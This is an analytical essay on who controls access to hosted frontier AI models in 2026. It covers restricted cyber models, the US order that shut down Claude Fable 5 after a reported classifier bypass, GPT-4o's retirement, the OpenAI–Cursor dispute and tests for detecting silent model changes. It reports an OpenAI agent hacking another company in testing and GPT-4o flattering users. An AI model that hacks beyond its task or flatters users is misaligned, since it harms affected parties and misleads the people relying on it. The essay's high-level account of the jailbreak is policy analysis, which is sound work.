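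The head start also helps only to the extent that defenders fix flaws in the meantime. Ten thousand serious flaws among roughly 50 partners is an average of 200 each, and somebody has to check every one, write a patch and install it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found over 400 flaws in the core of a single popular operating system. Models can help write patches, but a hospital may still put off installing one if that means restarting a machine that is keeping patients alive. Finding more zero-days also doesn't stop attacks through known, unpatched weaknesses, which according to Google were still the most common kind in November.

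Even so, the case for a short head start is fairly strong. The alternative in April was to give attackers and defenders the model on the same day, and an attacker needs only one flaw that defenders haven't fixed. Anthropic had also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models by September. That is consistent with restriction working, but Anthropic may have missed some misuse. The argument gets weaker as open-weight models catch up, because the restrictions then keep honest defenders from tools that attackers already have.

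### Who chooses the defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how security companies, which used to compete through talent, data and infrastructure, now also need access to the strongest models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, had Mythos Preview from the start. A smaller competitor without an invitation had to wait until October to apply for a Mythos model, and by then its rivals had been using one for six months.

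The providers have their own interests in who gets access. OpenAI regards sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune. A large customer brings in more than a volunteer who maintains a free program. Under OpenAI's rules, buying its services doesn't guarantee approval. But the company won't name Astra's alpha testers, so outsiders can't check whether it chose them for their importance to public safety. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation of its policies. Its rules mention reapplying after seven days, but they don't mention an appeal to anyone outside the company.

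Small organisations are at a disadvantage even when they qualify for access. A water company with one computer technician may be eligible for Defense Access, but the technician has to know that the programme exists, meet its login requirements and have time to deal with what the model finds. A freelance tester hired to attack clients' systems cannot apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Red, however skilled she is, because both are open only to organisations.

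The companies have tried to reach such defenders in other ways. In August Anthropic let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through a separate product and promised $35 million in credits for work on open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. OpenAI lets approved partners, such as security firms, use its restricted models on behalf of customers who have no access themselves. This is a sensible way to help a water company, which wants its systems repaired and has little use for a model that writes exploits. It also gives the approved firms more business and makes everyone else more dependent on them.

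Other countries have less influence still. "More than fifteen countries" leaves out most of the world, and Anthropic has widened access to Mythos in consultation with the US government. When the June order ended, some American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. A power company in Brazil or Indonesia that applies for Specialized Access has to satisfy a foreign company and, indirectly, a foreign government, which may prefer that certain flaws stay unpatched so its own spies can use them. I know of no evidence that the US government has blocked an application for that reason, but an applicant would have difficulty finding out if it had.

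The US government has also tried to influence public releases. The White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, though a version of that model was on ChatGPT's free plan by the end of the summer. A public authority has a better claim than a company to decide who may use a dangerous tool, provided that it follows published rules and gives reasons. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from industry and government might be the best long-term home for work like Glasswing, but in December it was still deciding who could join. Shevlane proposed a similar body in 2022.

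### Access for outside researchers

Nearly all the figures in this debate come from the companies that sell the models. *Behold Mythos!* noted that no independent evaluations of Mythos 5 were available when it came out. Government institutes such as AISI test models before release, but they cannot cover every question, and they depend on the companies' cooperation.

Researchers who want to check a provider's claims need permission to attack the guarded version, because the host may otherwise mistake their tests for a real attack and close their accounts. In the summer, Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. The submissions help Anthropic repair its classifiers, but the programme is no substitute for letting researchers choose their own questions and publish the answers, including unflattering ones.

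Measuring what the weights can do also requires a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's verification programme accepts individual researchers for Defense Access, but Defense Access is for people who protect systems, not people who study models. For Red Team Access, the programme lists companies' own testing teams, security firms and government teams as suitable applicants. A university group that wanted to measure how much Mythos helps beginners attack a simulated network would fit none of these descriptions.

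Researchers also need to know which system they are testing. The company Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its index of model ability, but it tested the model with the fallback on, so Opus 4.8 may have written some of the answers. Users are notified when that happens, but at launch Fable 5 also had hidden limits on requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic expected these limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A researcher testing Fable's skill at AI development could have underestimated it without realising. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

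Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards in July, August and September, so even a carefully measured jailbreak rate from June is weak evidence about the model in October. To repeat an experiment, researchers need a fixed version of both the model and its classifiers, or at least a dated record of the changes.

Providers have good reason to limit access to models without safeguards, since a university account is as easy to steal as any other. They could reduce the risk by running approved experiments on their own computers and giving researchers only the results, as Shevlane suggested. Someone other than the provider would still need to approve the experiments, because otherwise the provider could reject the studies most likely to embarrass it.

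## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5: a government order to a host

For three days, Anthropic decided who could use Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Then, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone, including Americans. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

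### Four hours and 38 minutes

Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday 9 June. The Commerce Department's letter arrived that Friday at 5:21 pm Eastern time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic announced that it would comply and that its other models would stay online.

The models remained available for some time after the order. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Willison (2026) noted that he could still use Fable at 9:01 pm. His script sent the model a one-word greeting about once a minute. The 36th request got an answer just before 9:58 pm, and the 37th failed at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

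Willison's program received error code 404, which web servers use when they can't find what someone has asked for, with the message "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8." Customers had to make this switch themselves, unlike the automatic fallback for flagged requests. Programs written to handle a missing model could catch the error and try again with the other name, but others stopped working. Some firms may have depended on Fable without having chosen it, because their software automatically adopted the newest Claude model.

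| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm | Willison's requests to Fable 5 begin to fail |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | A second letter lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
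| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

### Why Americans lost the model too

The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The export regulations do not count lawful permanent residents of the US as foreign. Anthropic would therefore have had to separate citizens and permanent residents from everyone else, and it had no reliable way to do so in real time.

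The information a host normally has about its users does little to show their citizenship or residency status. An internet address shows roughly where a device is, so a Canadian student in Boston looks the same as her American roommate, while an American on holiday in Rome looks foreign. A passport shows citizenship, but a foreign passport doesn't show whether its owner is a permanent resident of the US. Even a check that wrongly passed only one foreign user in a thousand would have let through 1,000 of every million, and the government could have treated each case as a violation.

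Checking users' nationality is even harder when programs use the API. A law firm's API key identifies the firm, not the paralegal who uploaded the contract, who may be a French citizen. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could break the rules if its foreign employees used the model indirectly, through an internal tool or an agent that called it. Anthropic would have needed every business customer to check its own staff, and some of those customers sell to other businesses, whose staff would need checking too.

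Checking a small group is much easier, which helps explain why Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5. The letter of 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the restriction on Mythos 5, but included no exemptions for Fable 5. For a few days, selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while Fable 5, which Anthropic had made safer for the public, was unavailable to everyone.

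### The reported bypass

The government acted because Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as described by David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner showed officials the bypass, which he said made a cyber weapon operable. The administration then asked Anthropic to repair the model or withdraw it. Anthropic refused, he said, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

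Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor, already known and ones that other public models could find. It had received only a spoken account of the government's concern. It later compared eight models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, which a letter to Anthropic could not affect.

There are two reasons not to accept this reply in full. First, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and did not mention in its first statement that Fable had also written code to exploit one of the flaws. It acknowledged this on 30 June. Second, the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so officials may have worried that if one kind of request got past the classifiers, others would too. Anthropic answers that the bypass reached only the probably harmless requests that it blocks as a safety margin. This is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it without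 seeing the report.

Amazon had a financial interest in Anthropic's success, so its researchers are unlikely to have invented the problem to hurt the company. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and might invest another $20 billion. Amazon also sells Claude through its cloud. But the researchers could have reported a real weakness without thinking it justified a global shutdown.

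### What the letter relied on

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters concern particular customers, whereas this one covered almost every foreigner in the world.

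Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a Commerce regulation that allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

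The second ground is a weak justification for the order, because a risk from Chinese or Russian intelligence does not explain a restriction on Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide licence requirement. The government also didn't explain in its letter what military intelligence use it meant to prevent.

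The order could cover people inside the United States because of the rule on *deemed exports*. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in Seattle who shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague has, under this rule, exported it to India.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

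The colleague in Seattle sees the design, but a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights. Whether the order was lawful depends largely on whether this difference matters, and that depends on what the controlled item is. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

The first is the weights, which fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights stay on the host's computers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees who can access the files, not ordinary users. It might also lock out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

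The model's answers might also count as the export. Export law covers information needed to develop or use a controlled item, which might include instructions for using software built for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter named the two models, not any kind of answer, and did not say which controlled items the answers would help someone build. The order also blocked answers that clearly contain no such information, such as a summary of a contract.

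That leaves access itself, which the order restricted. The department's own guidance is least favourable to the order on this point. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated the use of software over the internet as not being an export when no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

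The department could argue that hosted models are different because of the risk of distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing them to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that it can run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code. So access does not count as a release just because it makes laborious copying possible.

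The campaigns against Claude suggest that distillation is cheaper and more practical than this comparison implies. But a distiller doesn't obtain Claude's weights, so distillation is even further from a transfer of the original technology than reconstructing source code is. The argument is a good reason for Congress to regulate access, but it doesn't show that Congress already has.

The essay makes a weaker argument for Anthropic when it suggests that Fable might fall under the regulations' exemption for software that a company has already distributed widely. If users never received the model, it is hard to see how Anthropic distributed it to them.

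Opinions on the order's legality differ more in tone than in substance. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that remote use is an export. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange with the model as a release. The department's case seems strong for foreign employees who can access the weights but weak for ordinary users, who were nearly everyone affected by the order.

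### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, five months before the shutdown, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give Commerce the power it later claimed. The vote was 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS control a foreign person's access to an American item over a network if the Commerce Secretary finds that the item's use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

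The bill's supporters were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent time on advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the sponsor, Mike Lawler, said export controls as written did not apply to remote access. Another supporter described the bill as covering people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text printed in the record covers any "foreign person". Commerce could therefore use the bill to issue another order as broad as the one on Fable, if it made the required finding. It would have to tell two congressional committees about planned regulations, but would not need their approval.

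A pending bill doesn't prove that the government lacks a power, because Congress sometimes confirms existing powers. In this case, though, the sponsor's statement agrees with the bureau's guidance. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported on 30 July that the Senate had not yet voted, and said the bill had a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

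A court might have settled the question sooner. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion used Fable to develop its product and employed Canadian programmers in Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" in its complaint, quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

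Legion was seeking an injunction, so it had good reason to call the loss of Fable "existential", a strong word when Opus 4.8 was still available. Still, a small firm whose competitors also lost Fable may worry less about falling behind them than about missing a deadline. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which gave the company most of what it wanted, so the court may never have to decide whether access to a model is an export.

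### The terms of the return

Anthropic negotiated with the government for about two and a half weeks. In a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed a licence, even for deemed exports. Anthropic restored Fable to its own services the next day. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those companies to restore it.

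According to Anthropic, its new classifier blocked Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, and the answers that got through lacked the detail an attacker would need. The figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would handle a new one.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a congressional committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risk, and pointed to CAISI as the unit responsible for such assessments. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the department required a global licence. But CAISI may have reached this view only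 during the negotiations, and Anthropic may have chosen the most flattering part of it.

In its defence on 12 June, Anthropic pointed out that users had complained before the shutdown that Fable's safeguards were too broad. The new classifier added to the false alarms. MeriTalk reported that the extra fallbacks to Opus 4.8 during routine programming were meant to be temporary. Anthropic published how often the classifier blocked the technique, but not how often it wrongly blocked ordinary requests, so customers could not tell how much of their access to Fable had been restored.

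Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- Officials get early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff available to help test them.
- Anthropic tells the government about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and shares its threat reports before publishing them.
- It sets up teams and provides computing power for joint security research.
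- It helps develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic describes some of this as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation. But it made the new promises while its best product was offline, so it is hard to call them entirely voluntary. It also kept consulting the government on which further partners would get Mythos 5, even after the licence requirement ended.

Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, and later published a draft for comment. The scale covers how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the June bypass would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have let the two sides argue about evidence before the shutdown instead of after it. But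 the companies drafting it sell AI models or access to them, so a government would be unwise to rely on their scoring alone.

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a quite different arrangement. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyberattack abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

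Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners, whom they and the government would choose together. That release may come much earlier than the public release, which some news reports describe as the end of the 30 days. A rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

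The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before a developer releases one. Less than two weeks later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two models that were already on the market. The department relied on a different law, so its action did not formally contradict the order. But Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that, when the controls ended, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, which sounds much like the kind of approval the order had declined to create.

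In July, Kessler was asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models, according to S&P Global (2026). A company that ignores the voluntary process therefore risks a letter like Anthropic's. OpenAI cooperated when the White House asked it to initially limit GPT-5.6, but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

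The process remained voluntary under the government's later measures. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page voluntary agreement of 29 September in which six technology companies promised safety policies and outside audits. An order signed the same day directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

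### When should a government be able to switch a model off?

There are good reasons for a government to have this power. If someone found a universal jailbreak for Fable, attackers anywhere could use abilities close to those of Mythos until Anthropic fixed it. An order to the host could stop them within hours. The company may be slow to take the model offline, because it loses money every day the model is down. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power in an essay days before the letter.

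Some secrecy and haste are also defensible. If officials had published the bypass, attackers could have tried it, and a week's notice would have given them time to use it. But the government could have explained what kind of harm it feared without revealing the technique, as Anthropic did on 30 June. It could also have acted first and then promised an independent review within a few days.

The public learned what the letter contained only because Bloomberg obtained it. Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review. Applications for export licences go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but letters like this one do not require those departments' formal approval. Nobody outside the government and Anthropic could comment before the order took effect. A customer could sue afterwards, as Legion did, or Anthropic could apply for a licence, but neither would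 have restored the service that weekend.

Because the government published no reasons, other companies also could not tell what would lead to a similar order. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough, no company could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. The argument is sound if that was the government's standard, but the government never stated its standard. The silence also encouraged suspicion that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Defense Department had declared a supply-chain risk in February. The department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. Targeting is one possible explanation, but the request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about powerful models more generally.

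Export law was also poorly suited to the stated danger. The order applied only to foreigners, but an American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality perfectly, Fable would have remained available to American criminals and to foreign groups using stolen American accounts. The order worked as a safety measure only because Anthropic could not block foreigners alone and so cut off access for everyone.

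DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two members of Congress proposed an emergency power in July, after an OpenAI agent in testing had hacked another company. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the government's cybersecurity agency order developers to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. An opinion piece in CyberScoop objects that the problem is not so simple. For a hosted model, the means already exist, as Willison's script showed. It is harder to decide who may order a shutdown, on what evidence, and how a company can challenge it. The EU at least sets out its powers to withdraw a model in a published law, the AI Act.

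### The view from abroad

Anthropic's account of the order mentions no exception for allies. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but the order treated British citizens like other foreigners. The approval of 26 June covered organisations in the United States, which left foreign members of Project Glasswing at a disadvantage. A power company in an allied country could lose a tool for defending its network because of a dispute between the US government and an American company.

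There is little public record of how allied governments reacted. India, a partner of the United States but not a treaty ally, backed 12 AI projects after the ban, according to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026). Most of the projects were probably under way already, since governments rarely put together 12 in a few days, so the timing is only weak evidence that India was reacting to the ban. Anthropic later left the UK institute out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, reportedly for the first time, but that may be unrelated to the June order.

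Businesses were more outspoken. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, Andrew Bloster of the software security company Black Duck says security leaders around the world have become wary of depending on models that can disappear from the global market. He expects more interest in *sovereign AI*, models that a country or company controls itself. Another executive quoted in the article thinks the US could not have kept the restrictions much longer, because they put Western organisations at a disadvantage while China's models were improving.

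A foreign customer who switched to another American provider could still be cut off, because the Commerce Department could send that provider the same kind of letter. A provider in another country would answer mainly to its own government, which might have similar powers. An open-weight model on the customer's own hardware would keep running, though in June 2026 it would probably have been less capable than Fable.

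## GPT-4o's retirement and Cursor's cut-off: customers who depend on a host

Customers lost Claude Fable 5 because a government intervened, but providers also withdraw models for their own reasons. OpenAI retired GPT-4o after most users had moved to newer models. In August 2026 it announced that it would stop supplying models to the programming tool Cursor because it distrusted Cursor's new owner. Providers can also change a model without changing its name, and customers may find out only when their own work goes wrong.

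### The two retirements of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of them had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. Some had become attached to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). An April 2025 update to GPT-4o had led it to flatter people, so part of what they missed was probably the eagerness to please that OpenAI was trying to reduce.

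On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. This figure understates the demand, because people on the free plan could not choose GPT-4o at all. If about one user in twelve paid, as in the autumn of 2026, a little over 1% of subscribers were choosing it each day. With more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, that could have meant hundreds of thousands of people. But a host has to keep a model's weights loaded however few requests arrive, so it can't reasonably keep every old model available forever.

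According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep using GPT-4o inside Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with a customer's own instructions) until 3 April, longer than other users. The API did not change at the time, and OpenAI promised advance notice of any later API retirements. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT for most users on the same day as GPT-4o, six months after GPT-5's launch. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets large organisations and universities keep selected older models for a limited time.

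API customers sometimes lose a model before ChatGPT subscribers do. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from the API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it, but ChatGPT Pro subscribers could use it until June 2026.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a code editor in which programmers can choose among models from several companies. On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor and proposed to cut off access on 12 November. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner.

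OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) argues that the company could not trust SpaceX to follow OpenAI's terms of service. It says that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also felt more responsible for how customers would use its next model, Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity a few days later. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, but said it would not supply any new models during that time.

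Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that the company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He added that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Musk wrote that he couldn't care less. Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Anthropic said within hours of the notice that it would provide more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

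OpenAI had a real reason to distrust Musk, who had admitted xAI's breach. But it was also in a long feud with him, and he had sued it for $150 billion and lost in May because a jury found that he had sued too late. Truell's complaint is also fair, because Cursor's own conduct did not prompt the notice. A change of ownership can cut a customer off from its supplier even if the customer has followed every rule.

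After the cut-off, programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts or installing OpenAI's own coding extension. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) points out that connecting an account would have cost extra and would not have worked for autocomplete, background agents or automations. OpenAI was therefore willing to serve the same programmers in the same editor, as long as they were its direct customers.

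On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without naming a new date. On 2 December it announced an agreement that kept its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and added the GPT-6 family, including Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement includes stronger protections for how customers use OpenAI's models and their outputs. The mention of outputs suggests OpenAI was worried about distillation.

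Neither company has published the protections or the price, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI got the guarantees it wanted or gave up on them. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX may hope to rent computing capacity to OpenAI. The cut-off never happened, but for three months the dispute forced Cursor's customers to plan for it and kept them from getting OpenAI's newest models through Cursor's contract.

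### What the Pentagon and Anthropic told a court

In March 2026, a federal court in California had to consider what a provider can do to a model a customer is already using. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude, or alter its behaviour, before or during a military operation if it thought the military was crossing the company's limits. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public-sector business, replied in a sworn statement that the company had no access that would let it do this and no remote kill switch, and that any update would need the approval of the government and its cloud provider.

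Ramasamy's account is plausible for a model on closed government networks. On Amazon Bedrock, too, Anthropic cannot enter the accounts where its models run. The government's fear is more realistic for Anthropic's ordinary service, as the June shutdown later showed. Even on a closed network, Anthropic could refuse to supply the next model, leaving the military with an increasingly outdated one. Where the model runs therefore matters more than what the provider promises, and most customers have no closed network.

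### Changes that customers may not see

Providers announce many changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, for instance, state that an update to one of ChatGPT's models on 3 March 2026 reduced unnecessary caveats. A firm whose staff relied on those caveats could at least learn that there would be fewer of them.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, was the first well-known attempt to measure changes from outside. It compared the answers of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 to the same questions. One test asked whether numbers were prime, using only prime numbers, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then tried composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version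 almost always "composite". They concluded that the model's usual answer had changed and that neither version could really determine whether a number was prime.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou then repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and composites. Accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The June score supports the objection, because a model that always gives the same answer gets 50% on such a test. The March score is too high for that, so the earlier version seems to have done more than guess. The researchers attribute the drop partly to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. A customer whose program depended on the old behaviour would have had a problem whether or not GPT-4 had lost any ability.

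A model's answers can also get worse without anyone intending to change the model. After users complained about Claude in August 2025, Anthropic published a post-mortem in September describing three overlapping bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request sent to the wrong type of server. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software miss the most likely next token.

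Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of high demand. Its tests had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The bugs also showed up differently on the three kinds of chip Claude runs on, and privacy rules kept engineers from simply reading the conversations users were complaining about.

When a model's weights are public, outsiders can run it themselves and compare its answers with a host's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this with Meta's Llama models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). On 11 of 31 commercial services, the answers differed from the original model's by more than chance would explain. A host may, for example, store the weights at lower precision to save memory, or use different settings. Customers who thought they were buying the published model were getting something else, though the difference doesn't show that the answers were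 worse or that the host was cheating.

Resellers are a greater risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 17 unofficial services, used in 187 academic papers, that claimed to sell access to well-known models. In nearly half the tests of a model's identity, the answers did not match the advertised model. Some published findings attributed to a well-known model may therefore have come from a different one.

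### How to test for a change

A customer can check whether a hosted model has changed without the host's help. The customer chooses a fixed set of prompts that resemble the real work, including cases where each possible answer is the right one. While the model is working well, the customer runs each prompt several times, because the model may answer differently each time, and saves the answers with the date, the model's name and all the settings. Later, the customer runs the same prompts again in the same way and tests whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain, which statisticians call a *two-sample test*.

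Suppose a model gets 84 of 100 questions right in March and 51 of 100 in June. If nothing has changed, the best estimate of its accuracy combines both runs, which gives 135 of 200, or 67.5%. The typical chance variation in the difference between two such runs is

√(0.675 × 0.325 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.066

The actual difference is 0.33, so

*z* = 0.33 / 0.066 ≈ 5

If nothing had changed, a difference this large in either direction would occur less than once in a million tests. The customer can be almost certain that something changed, but the difference alone doesn't show why. If the model lost most of its points on prime numbers, for example, the cause may be a change in how it tends to answer.

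Small changes are much harder to detect. A fall from 84 to 80 gives a *z* of about 0.7, which is ordinary for two runs of the same model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of four percentage points, the customer would need more than 1,400 questions in each run. Since both runs use the same questions, a test that counts only the questions whose result changed often needs fewer. Ten samples of one prompt all test the same piece of knowledge, so they can't replace ten different prompts.

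Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Someone who tests every day and reacts to any result that would occur by chance one time in twenty will get about 18 false alarms a year. Reacting only when *z* is above 3 or below −3 reduces this to about one.

A score can stay the same while the answers become longer, colder or harder for a program to read. Gao, Liang and Guestrin therefore measured how much the text of two sets of answers differed, using the same kind of measure as for detecting distillation. A program then mixes all the answers, splits them at random many times and measures the difference for each split. If hardly any random split gives a difference as large as the real one, the two sets probably come from different models. With about ten samples per prompt, the method had a median 77% chance of detecting alterations the researchers had made on purpose.

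The tests don't cost much. At Fable 5's launch price, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost $25 plus a little for the prompts. But customers of a closed model have no published original to compare it with, only the answers it gave them earlier, so they have to start testing before anything goes wrong. A dishonest host could also recognise the test prompts and treat them specially, or send only a few requests in a hundred to a cheaper model, which a small test would probably miss.

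### What customers can do, and what it costs

A customer who detects a change still needs something to switch to. The usual protections help with different problems.

| | Hidden change | Planned retirement | Dispute with the provider | Sudden government order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Helps, but fixes only the model | No help | No help | No help |
| Notice period | Helps if it covers changes | Gives time | Gives time | No help |
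| Contract | May give a right to compensation | May guarantee a minimum life | Depends on the exit clauses | Probably little help |
| Second supplier | Allows a switch | Allows a switch | Allows a switch | Helps if the order does not cover it |
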